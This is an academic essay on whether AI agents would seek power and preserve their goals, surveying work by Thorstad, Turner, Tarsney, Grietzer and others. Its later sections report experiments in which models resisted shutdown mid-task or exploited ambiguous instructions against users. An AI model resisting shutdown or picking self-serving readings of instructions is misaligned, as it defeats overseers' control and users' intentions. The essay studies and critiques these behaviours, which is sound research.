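The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realization*: several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
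- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Wanting a monthly salary is also very different from wanting to rule the world.

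To get from goal realization to goal pursuit, we have to assume that the agent sees a reason to pursue whatever would help achieve its goals, and that nothing else it cares about outweighs that reason. To reach catastrophic goal pursuit, we also have to assume one of two possibilities that Thorstad describes. The agent might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or it might value some goal so highly that the amount it could achieve would outweigh the harm. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, but it would not be dangerous.

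Bostrom's imagined agents have no such competing concerns. A machine that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi has reason to pursue whatever helps it calculate more of them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely anyone is to build such a machine. One worry is that designers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. He thinks we can learn little from such failures about more capable systems, which understand human instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may act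 differently from how it answers when it has a task and the tools to carry it out, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### A choice between one room and two

Researchers have also tried to prove that most agents would seek power. The best-known theorems, from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concern Markov decision processes and are based on a way of counting.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one final state, A. Going right lets it choose between two, B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the values of A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the highest, and

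P(the best state is on the right) = P(B is best) + P(C is best) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

With ten final states on the right and one on the left, the probability would be 10/11. If A is being switched off, and the other states are things the agent can do only while running, most assignments of values favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues' result does not depend on choosing a particular distribution. We can take any set of values and rearrange them among the states. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the 3 ends up on the right in four of the six arrangements. The general theorem, as Thorstad presents it, compares two actions that each lead to a region the agent cannot otherwise reach. If one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, at least as many arrangements favour entering the first as the second. Turner and colleagues also define a state's power, roughly, as how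 well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. States with more options have at least as much power on most arrangements.

The agent in the small case need not care about keeping its options open. Suppose A is worth 2 to it, B is worth 1 and C is worth 3. It goes right to reach C, and B makes no difference to its choice. An agent that most wants A goes left and loses nothing by having fewer options. The 2/3 probability reflects our uncertainty about what the agent wants. We can use it to predict what an agent with randomly chosen values would do, but it gives no particular agent a reason to go right.

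Whether most agents would seek more options also depends on how much they lose by doing so and how much better the best option is likely to be. Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and going right subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent gets. The probability that going right is better then falls from 0.67 to about 0.47.

Thorstad objects that nobody chooses an AI system's values by shuffling numbers. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up preferring to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, training makes some values much more likely than others. People who worry about misaligned AI can reply that training often doesn't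 produce what its designers intended, as with the Lego bricks. That may be so, but it is an empirical claim about training and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Another objection is that the result depends on what we count as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the small case, we could split A into three states, where the agent counts white, black or brown sheep. There are now three final states on the left and two on the right, so the same calculation gives a probability of 3/5 that the best state is on the left. If we accept this result, we can prevent agents from resisting shutdown by adding enough colours of sheep to Dreamland. It is much more plausible that a sensible agent would not care about the colour. In that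 case, we cannot predict its behaviour by counting states until we know which differences between them matter to it.

Even if most agents would avoid being switched off, they might not try to take over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their definition of power also doesn't depend on what the agent does with it. An agent has more power in their sense if it is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

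### Extreme resources or moderate ones?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin questions the claim that more resources help with almost any goal. On a common view, a person has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of her goals, meaning that it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin asks what baseline that likelihood should be compared with.

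One answer is that an action promotes a goal only if it makes achieving the goal more likely than not doing the action would. But suppose Artie wants a job and can email the department chair, the dean or the president. He will certainly get the job if he emails the chair or the dean, and he will not get it if he emails the president. If he doesn't email the chair, he will email the dean. Emailing the chair therefore makes him no more likely to get the job than not emailing the chair, so on this answer it does not promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he will achieve it. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Emailing the chair promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the president, but not compared with emailing the dean.

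For almost any goal, seeking extreme levels of resources makes success more likely than seeking none. However, this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two, which we could prevent by making moderate resources easy to get. Sharadin rejects the more alarming claim that almost every agent has a reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources. If his goal is to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store, a dollar will do as well as a million, and someone whose goal is to be middle class had better not acquire too much. He also rejects a version of the argument on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and he concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared.

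Bostrom had already considered an apparently modest goal, making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specifications. Each check would raise the probability of success by less than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do and lost nothing by using the resources, it would keep checking and keep acquiring more resources to do so.

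This is a good reply to the claim that moderate resources are always just as good, but it works only for some agents. The agent has to treat even a tiny increase in probability as worth pursuing, and acquiring more resources must not have drawbacks or risks that outweigh the gain. The goal also has to leave time for more checking, which buying gum *right now* does not. People often stop well before this point. Someone who counted 32 paperclips for the thousandth time would be pursuing her goal thoroughly, but we would suspect that she had misunderstood why anyone wanted paperclips. As Way argued about ordinary means, we can sensibly take one that is good enough without looking for the best.

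### Power when nobody knows the goal

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if we selected its basic desires at random. He finds that instrumental rationality would bias the agent towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or give it more options later. He finds no similar bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow therefore thinks that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports the fear that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

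It is not obvious how far Gallow's findings count against Bostrom. Money and computing power are often valuable because they give an agent more choices later, so a bias towards having more choices later may sometimes produce a bias towards acquiring money and computing power. But that depends on the situation, and Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold in a wide range of situations.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence argument. He defines an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one option lets an agent bring about every distribution that another option does, and more. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximizer with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option with the wider range. If the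 range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that option and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the description of an option with a wider range, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed, but it can also do other things.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so Tarsney also asks whether there is a complete ranking of situations by power that predicts what such an agent will prefer. He proves that there isn't. To adapt his proof to four outcomes, suppose the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6. One possible agent is easy to please and values three of the outcomes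 at 1 and the other at 0. Another is hard to please and values only one of the outcomes at 1. Their expected utilities are:

| | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other prefers the power to pursue the one good outcome. We can't say which option gives more useful power until we know something about what the agent wants.

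Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Whatever such agents want, having that power would be at least nearly as good for them as any alternative, and often much better. If future AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, seeking power may be risky and may rule out things they want, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life". In that case, convergence might not be very informative about them. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

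He also points out that an agent can have power, in his sense, without taking it from anyone else. If a group of friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. He assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, and he leaves open what changes if an agent dislikes the act of seeking power.

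### Must an agent keep its goals?

Both Bostrom and Gallow expect rational agents to preserve their goals. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing that goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to a goal it has. While it has the goal, it can take the means to achieve it, and once it drops the goal, it no longer has that goal to pursue. The agent might have chosen its ends badly, but that would be a failure of what they call ends-rationality, which concerns whether an agent has good reasons for its ends. Proponents of instrumental convergence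 appeal only to means-rationality, so they cannot make this criticism.

This fits the wide-scope requirement of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that a person can satisfy that requirement by giving up her end. Maya did this when she could not face choosing a concert.

One reply is that an agent deciding to abandon a goal still has that goal, and can see that keeping it is a means to achieving it. Suppose that on Monday Maya intends to play a difficult quartet in the summer, and a hypnotist offers to remove her interest in music the next day. If she gives up the quartet and accepts, her intentions are coherent. But if she accepts while still intending to play, and knows that she will not play unless she refuses, she is means-end incoherent on Monday. Southan and colleagues could correctly answer that in the summer she will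 have no goal that she has failed to achieve, but her mistake was in how she combined her attitudes on Monday. The timing problem is more convincing when an agent simply drops a goal than when it arranges to lose a goal it still has.

Another reply concerns how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine collects ten stamps a day and wants as many as possible. Tonight it can switch to wanting and collecting coins. By the end of tomorrow, it will have twenty stamps if it keeps its goal, or ten stamps and ten coins if it switches. If it evaluates both days by what it wants now, keeping its goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10, so it will keep its goal. If it evaluates each day by what it will want on that day, both options are worth 20, so it has no reason to prefer either.

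Models of expected utility normally evaluate future outcomes by an agent's present preferences, and defenders of goal preservation can say that this is part of caring about the future. In Fehige's example, a man who likes the thought of flowers on his grave wants them there even though he will not be around to want them. This seems right for many human goals. It is less clear whether every machine we would describe as having a goal must evaluate the future this way, and an argument about nearly all possible agents needs some reason to think so. Tarsney sets the issue aside by assuming that his agents are certain their preferences will not change.

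Even if Southan and colleagues are right that a machine may rationally abandon its goal, keeping the goal may also be rational. The machine may also need energy and money now to pursue whatever goal it currently has. The timing problem therefore does not directly undermine the rest of Bostrom's list, although a machine that cares little about keeping its goals has less reason to survive in order to achieve them.

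Bostrom allows for several exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete part of a complicated goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. People who decide to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. He also suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and he distinguishes learning about a goal from changing it.

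Specifying a goal does not fall clearly on either side of that distinction. When Maya decided that she wanted a quiet concert, her end changed, and it is not clear that she was just discovering what it had already been. But going to a quiet concert would still satisfy her earlier end of going to a concert. An agent could therefore protect a general goal while allowing itself to specify it. If it blocked even this kind of change, it might never be able to act on a vague goal.

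### Convergence without reasoning about means

Defenders of the convergence argument can make the stronger point that the agent doesn't have to reason about means at all, as long as its behaviour reliably selects for certain outcomes. Bostrom allows that a powerful "optimization process" might contain nothing like human beliefs or desires. Tarsney represents an agent's instrumental goals simply as dispositions to choose one branch of a decision tree over another. In the two-room case, the instructions "go right, then go to C" would produce the same behaviour as careful thought.

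Suppose engineers test thousands of programs for a delivery robot and keep the ones that deliver the most parcels. Robots that run out of power deliver fewer, so the programs they keep make the robot recharge in time. These programs need not contain anything like the thought that the robot must recharge in order to deliver parcels. The engineers' selection leads to the recharging, as the instrumental step leads to Maya taking the bus. So showing that a machine does not deliberate as people do is not enough to answer Omohundro and Bostrom.

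However, the behaviour has to keep producing the outcome when circumstances change. If the robot recharges only when it sees a green light, because the chargers in training all had one, it may run out of power in a building where the lights are blue. A robot that looked for power from any source would be more useful, but also more likely to take power that someone else needed. Even that robot would not necessarily take as much power as it could get. The engineers would have selected for hoarding only if it had led to more deliveries and had not conflicted with anything else they selected for.

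The outcome also has to be definite enough for us to say what would help bring it about. Otherwise we could describe any behaviour as selecting for something, just as Shah could describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. "Parcels delivered" is definite, so we can work out how much power the robot needs. If the engineers wanted a robot to look after the building's residents, they would first have to decide how far this meant bringing them parcels, keeping them company or leaving them alone.

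## Would agents that reason in other ways still seek power and resources?

Maya would rather play viola herself on Sunday than hire a better violist. The theorems about power-seeking mostly leave out preferences like this, because they concern agents that care only about which states they reach. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* contrasts preferences over future states of the world with preferences over whole histories, which can include what the agent did. An agent with preferences over histories might turn down power because it objects to what it would have to do to get it, or seek power because it enjoys ordering people about.

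### Counting actions as well as outcomes

In the small case with one final state on the left and two on the right, the best state was on the right with probability 2/3. This is because the right side, in the terms of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a copy of the left side and one more state.

Now suppose the agent makes one more move after either turn, by pressing a white button or a black one. On the right, white leads to B and black leads to C. On the left, both buttons leave the agent in A. If it cares only about the final state, the probability is still 2/3. But suppose it also cares about what it does, so that pressing white in A can be worth more to it than pressing black there. It then has four histories to compare: left and white, left and black, right and white, and right and black. If we draw their values independently from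 the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and

P(the best history goes right) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Turner has proved a general version of this for an agent that always has the same number of actions to choose from and knows what each will do. If going right is best under some assignment of values to sequences of actions, then swapping the values of the sequences that start with right and those that start with left makes going left best. Each assignment that makes one turn best can therefore be paired with one that makes the other best.

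Turner's own example is an agent that flips pixels on a screen. In a small version, the screen has four pixels and shows whether the agent is still in control. The agent makes three moves and flips one pixel each time. If it flips pixel 1 first, the screen freezes and its other two moves do nothing. If it flips pixel 2 first, they work normally. Either way it can continue with any of sixteen pairs of moves. After a freeze, all sixteen look the same. Otherwise they all look different, although they lead to only seven different final screens. The probability that the best option starts with pixel 2 rather than pixel 1 depends on what we assign random values to:

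| What has value | Options after freezing | Options after keeping control | Probability that keeping control is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The final screen | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The sequence of moves | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |

The last row counts moves that have no effect. If a machine can't press buttons while switched off, the left side of the small case has only one history, and the probability goes back to 2/3. The colours of the sheep in Dreamland raised the same problem.

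Even if we accept the figure of 1/2, it doesn't show that real agents are safe. An even chance of resisting shutdown would be alarming. The figure also describes agents that hardly anyone would want to build. Turner notes that if we assign values to sequences of actions at random, the best behaviour will tend to look like random twitching. But engineers who select programs for delivering parcels will probably get ones that behave as if outcomes mattered. A utility function over actions can also assign its highest values to whichever sequences bring in the most money. The average of 1/2 includes both agents like that and agents that would avoid money, so it doesn't help us tell which kind someone has built.

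*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out a similar limit in the original theorems, which do not establish that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems will inevitably seek power. Turner's later work with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It finds that many ways of making decisions still tend to lead to power-seeking if they are retargetable, which means roughly that someone could redirect them towards different outcomes by changing a setting. So we can't dismiss the worry just because real machines reason imperfectly, but we still need to know what training has directed a machine towards, including which of its own actions it treats as mattering.

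### A safe reading or a convenient one

Suppose the engineers tell their robot to keep the building's residents safe. If it takes this to mean preventing as many accidents as possible, it has a reason to lock the doors. But it might first ask what sort of safety the residents want, and conclude that they want to be safe while living as they choose. Locking the doors would not achieve that end, so the robot has no reason to consider it. Working out the end in this way seems better than having the robot search for the most effective means and then check them against a list of prohibitions, since whoever wrote the list may have forgotten something.

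But the robot could also choose a reading that suits it. It might decide that "safe" means having no accidents on record, and stop keeping records. Richardson's first condition rules this out, because the residents could still have accidents that nobody recorded. The condition does not rule out "safe under the robot's constant supervision", since anyone who is safe under supervision is safe. This reading passes the test in the same way as Maya's plan to take her father to the cellar, and it gives the robot a reason to take control of the building.

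*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports that some language models interpret ambiguous wording in ways that suit their goals. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to keep as many objects (such as gold rings) as it could, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and it generally did so even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked it separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always said more than one. In another experiment, a tax rule joined three conditions with "and" and "or", which could be grouped in two ways. Some models tended to choose the grouping that gave the lower tax, and switched groupings when the researchers swapped the rates.

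These are older models, and some of the other models tested usually gave away more than one object. The researchers had also given the models an aim that conflicted with the user's, so the experiments don't measure how often a model will look for a convenient reading without such an aim. But they show that a model can correctly identify what someone means and still act on another reading. An agent that is good at specifying ends may simply be better at finding readings that suit it.

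Agents can also interpret an ambiguous instruction differently without either interpretation being dishonest. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes tests with an airline's rules. Customers with the cheapest tickets could upgrade them but not change flights, while customers with better tickets could do so. The rules did not say whether a customer with the cheapest ticket could upgrade and then change flights. Some agents tried this and others refused, and both responses were defensible.

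The robot will need means to achieve its end, however well it chooses that end. Making twenty cups of tea at four o'clock takes less electricity than making as much tea as possible, so a more specific end may require fewer resources. But caring for the residents in the way they most want might take more staff and money than just preventing accidents.

### When no substitute will do

An agent has fewer ways to achieve an end if its own actions have to be part of that end. Maya's father, for example, could not vote by altering the club's tally. Tampering with an opponent's program could help a machine that only wants to win at chess, but not one that wants to play chess well, because tampering is not playing chess. The second machine doesn't need a rule against tampering, so it has no such rule to work around.

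This restricts what the machine does at the board but not what it does to be able to play. It would play just as well on stolen electricity, and Maya could play beautifully on a stolen viola. So the restriction does least to limit the steps that the convergence argument is mainly about, such as getting resources and staying in operation.

Valuing an activity for its own sake could even give an agent a reason to want more resources. Playing chess is atelic in Setiya's sense, because no number of games completes it. An agent that wants to be playing chess therefore always has some use for a computer, unlike an agent that only wants to win one game. But it doesn't have to want to play as much as possible. Maya, for example, is happy to play on Sundays, partly because she has other things to do the rest of the week.

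### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In his 2026 Gradient essay *After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He thinks people instead fit their actions to practices, a term he adapts from MacIntyre. For Grietzer, a practice consists of actions, resources, dispositions to act and standards for judging actions, which together develop and promote the practice itself. His formula for acting within a practice is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics.

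Grietzer takes mathematics as his main case because the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. He turns this into a condition on practices. Among the things a person can do *as a mathematician*, the excellent ones must usually also be about the best for producing excellent mathematics later. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics 100 billion dollars in return for Jacob Lurie doing some long division by hand, Lurie could help the subject more by doing the division than by proving a theorem. But such offers are rare, and a mathematician can normally help mathematics most, *within mathematics*, by doing it well.

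Grietzer thinks this makes people's attempts to shape the future safer. Scientists who care only about spreading what they think is true might resort to fraud, bribery and slander. If they instead submit their research for others to judge, they can do less damage when they are wrong. This seems to be the best part of his argument, because it doesn't require an agent to have the right view of what the future should be. An AI mathematician that promoted mathematics mathematically would try to influence the subject only through its work, and would have no interest in bribing an editor.

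It is harder to say which actions belong to doing mathematics. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He asks the same about an AI that opens a programming console, searches for new papers or "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks a practice like mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude harvesting Earth, though he allows that there may be several good ways to draw them.

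But mathematicians do need offices and buses. Grietzer therefore describes *support practices*, such as raising money, coaching and therapy, which have their own standards for how to help another practice. A good couples' therapist helps a relationship without becoming part of it. These standards may not protect anyone outside the practice being helped. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that follows them fully when treating a couple there, but dismantles Earth for computing power so that it can treat the couple even better.

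To deal with the therapist, he adds virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything an agent does. An agent devoted to kindness wants to be kind in the future, but it tries to bring this about by kind means. Grietzer proposes that such an agent rate each available action a by

U(a) = K(a) + F(a).

Here K depends on how kind the action is, and F depends on how much kindness the agent expects in its later actions if it takes this one. Both have limits, and the limit on F is lower. Suppose K runs from 0 to 1 and F from 0 to 0.3, and the agent has a sick friend. Staying with him gets 0.9 for K and 0.05 for F, a total of 0.95. Leaving him with a neighbour while it takes a nursing class gets 0.75 and 0.25, a total of 1, so the agent goes to the class. Robbing him to pay for a lifetime of good works gets 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.4. F can't make up for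 a loss of more than 0.3 in K, however much kindness the robbery would make possible later.

Grietzer applies the same idea to transparency. An AI that tried to maximize its transparency over its lifetime might deceive people now to stop them from making it less transparent later. An AI that promoted transparency transparently would rarely do this, because the deception would count heavily against any plan that included it. This also addresses Bostrom's worry that agents will protect their goals. The second AI may still care about what it will value in the future, but it has strong reasons not to protect its values dishonestly.

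### Do practices have stable boundaries?

Practices need resources, and some practitioners could get more of them by leaving the practice for a while. Grietzer's example is an actor who could become President of the United States and then turn to the theatre, where famous directors would be eager to work with him. An actor who stays in the practice might instead start at a regional theatre, act well, and attract better directors as his reputation grows. Grietzer says that for training to work, there must usually be a route of this second kind that roughly makes up for not seeking power more generally. This is plausible for acting, since people learn to act by playing small parts and mostly don't by being president. It is less clear for an AI mathematician. If doubling its computing power would help it more than a year of good proofs, the condition may fail in the cases where people worry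 most about machines seeking resources.

The boundaries of a practice can also move. On Grietzer's account, a practice's standards develop partly through its members' attempts to meet them, so we should expect today's mathematicians to disagree with those of the next century about what counts as mathematics. This is harmless when many people with other commitments take part. But if most working mathematicians were copies of one AI, they could gradually decide that acquiring computers was part of mathematics. They would be defining their own practice, and might well define it to suit themselves. Grietzer could reply that kindness and honesty would restrain them. That seems right, but then the boundaries of mathematics would be doing little to restrain them.

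One could also object that a machine's virtues are just policies that somebody programmed into it. Part of this objection is weak. Grietzer accepts that any policy can be described as maximizing some utility function, and his own formula for kindness is a utility function. This doesn't undermine his view, just as it didn't undermine Maya's reasons for playing in the quartet. It also matters little that someone else put the virtue there, since people learn to be kind from parents who praise and scold them.

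A more serious form of the objection concerns the ratings. Grietzer suggests that developers could train an agent with a reward model, a program, probably based on a language model, that scores the agent's actions for kindness. If the reward model gives a high score to taking over a hospital for the patients' own good, the formula will favour the takeover. Grietzer wants developers to use each trained agent to build a better reward model and have human experts check the result. This might work, but the agent's safety would depend on the experts noticing the reward model's mistakes. It also isn't clear that machines would develop these virtues as practices of their own, rather than imitate standards people had imposed on them.

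*Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* reaches a formula like Grietzer's while keeping means-end reasoning. It argues that developers can't simply do without such reasoning, because it is much of what makes AI useful. But an agent is part of the world its actions change, so it should consider how they will affect its own character. Anton, for example, could get a new laptop by lying about the age of his old one. If lying would make him more likely to lie in future, and he wants to be honest, he has a reason to tell the truth. Similarly, a machine that wants peace might pursue it peacefully rather than conquer the world, because conquest would make the machine more violent.

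The conclusion is similar, but here the machine acts peacefully as a means of keeping its peaceful values. If it could save a copy of those values, conquer the world and then restore the copy, it would no longer have this reason to avoid conquest. And if its values stayed fixed while it was working, a single violent act might not affect them. An agent that valued acting peacefully for its own sake would still object to the conquest.

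### A cook who will need the oven again

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that goals we pursue only as means may be safer than final goals. Suppose a man's only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care if the oven melts. But while he is buying the cocoa powder, he does care about the oven, because he still needs it. His goal of getting cocoa therefore implicitly includes not ruining the other things he needs for the cake.

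The limits become broader if he is a chef whose final goal is the success of a restaurant. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he has a reason to look after equipment he isn't using today. Other chefs are cooking too, so he should put the eggs back where they can find them, or tell them where the eggs are. All the chefs need clean plates, counter space and money. On the usual argument, this gives each chef a reason to grab them first. But a chef who is baking the cake *for the restaurant* has a reason to leave plates for the others, and even to wash some.

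This is right about instrumental steps, for the same reason that Kenny should not bake the giant loaf. But the limits come from the shared end and protect only what serves it. Wentworth and Lorell recognize that the chef may not mind ruining a taxi driver in another city.

They hope that instrumental convergence can extend the protection. Most people need many of the same things, so an agent that avoided interfering with anyone's supply of them would mostly stay out of everyone's way. They therefore suggest building an AI with no final goals, whose highest goals are the kind the chef has when he bakes the cake. Such an agent would also try to be predictable and to let others find out what it was doing.

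It isn't clear what such an agent would do. The man has a reason to buy cocoa only because he wants a cake. The agent could take its ends from the people around it, but those ends conflict. If two restaurants want the last free site in town, the agent can't help one without hindering the other, and it can't choose between them just by noticing that both need premises. It might also overlook people who need something unusual. Almost everybody needs money, but Maya's quartet needs a viola and somewhere to play late on a Sunday, and an agent that protected only the most widely useful things might give the room to someone else. Wentworth and Lorell present the idea as a direction for research, and they suggest, among other things, training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared tasks to see what it learns.

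### Ends that come from outside

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, is less optimistic about removing these tendencies by changing how machines reason. He treats AI systems as complex artefacts, which get their ends from the people who design, train and use them. An oak tree grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that.

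Fourie then applies Aristotle's notion of *hypothetical necessity*. Something is hypothetically necessary if a given end can't be achieved without it, as a house can't be built without bricks and beams. Similarly, if developers reward a system for carrying out long plans and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody told it to. Other behaviour arises by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. An AI system's training, its users' requests and its surroundings can likewise combine in ways that nobody planned. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of these systems, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans, instead of trying to eliminate them like bugs.

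His account explains why Grietzer's AI mathematician would still need electricity. It needs computers to do mathematics, whether or not it thinks of mathematics as a goal. But hypothetical necessity supports only part of the usual list of instrumental goals. A house needs some bricks, but that doesn't justify buying every brick in the country. Most of the power that people worry about would be useful to a machine but not necessary.

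People may still be able to eliminate a tendency that isn't a bug. On Fourie's account, the tendency depends on the agent's goal, the length of time and the surroundings, so changing one of these may remove it. A robot that plans only until this evening has no reason to store power for next month. It would also be bad at preparing the building for winter, so developers would have to decide whether removing the tendency was worth the lost usefulness.

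In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the claim that machines get their ends from outside. He argues that living things have an inner drive to keep themselves going, whereas language models produce text for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so they have no motive to dominate anyone or to stay switched on. However, an agent can need something for a goal it has taken from someone else. A travel agent who books Maya's trip needs her money for the tickets, even though he doesn't want to hear the trio himself.

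Heylighen also appeals to the frame problem, which he describes as an explosion in the number of possibilities an agent would have to consider. No computer could evaluate them all, so no machine could calculate a realistic utility function, and he thinks this rules out the convergence of instrumental goals. But animals can't do the calculation either. Heylighen says evolution has given them internal shortcuts instead, such as a sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before it is poisoned. Squirrels also store nuts without calculating the value of doing so for every possible winter. Training could similarly give a machine the habit of acquiring money or computing power because these had usually helped in the past, and the frame problem wouldn't prevent this. Heylighen may be right that today's language models have no such habit, but we would have to study them to find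 out.

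## What do tests of AI agents show about how they get from an instruction to an action?

Suppose Maya asks a program on her laptop to keep trying for two returned tickets until it gets them, and goes to bed. She has also set the laptop to shut down at midnight. When the shutdown warning appears, the program postpones the shutdown. It may have done so because it can't buy tickets while the laptop is off, which would be an instrumental step. Or it may have interpreted "until you get them" to mean that the tickets mattered more to Maya than the shutdown, which would be a specifying step.

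One way to find out is to make the instruction clearer. If Maya adds that the laptop should shut down even if there are no tickets yet, a program that was only trying to do what she meant will stop, but one with a goal that her words can't change will carry on.

However, both steps can occur together. The program might first conclude that Maya cares most about the tickets, and then postpone the shutdown as a means to getting them. Her clearer instruction would change the end, so the program would no longer need to postpone the shutdown. If it stops postponing, we can conclude that Maya could change the end it was reasoning from, but not that it never reasoned about means.

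It also helps to let the program finish first. If the shutdown comes after it has bought the tickets, staying on no longer helps it to get them. The two tests together separate three explanations:

| Why the program stays on | Maya says the shutdown comes first | The shutdown comes after the tickets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It thinks she wants the tickets at any cost | Stops | Stops |
| It is set on getting the tickets, whatever she says | Stays on | Stops |
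| It wants to stay on, whatever its task | Stays on | Stays on |

The table assumes the program has only one motive. A program that mildly preferred to stay on, but always obeyed a clear order, would behave like the first.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a very similar experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

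The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when they said the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

GPT-5 and o3 behaved much as predicted in the first row of the table. Grok 4's behavior is harder to interpret. The second instruction made little difference, although it had already removed most of the ambiguity, at least for a human reader. The last instruction was also more forceful, so it might have worked on a model that interpreted the earlier wording correctly but prioritized finishing the problems.

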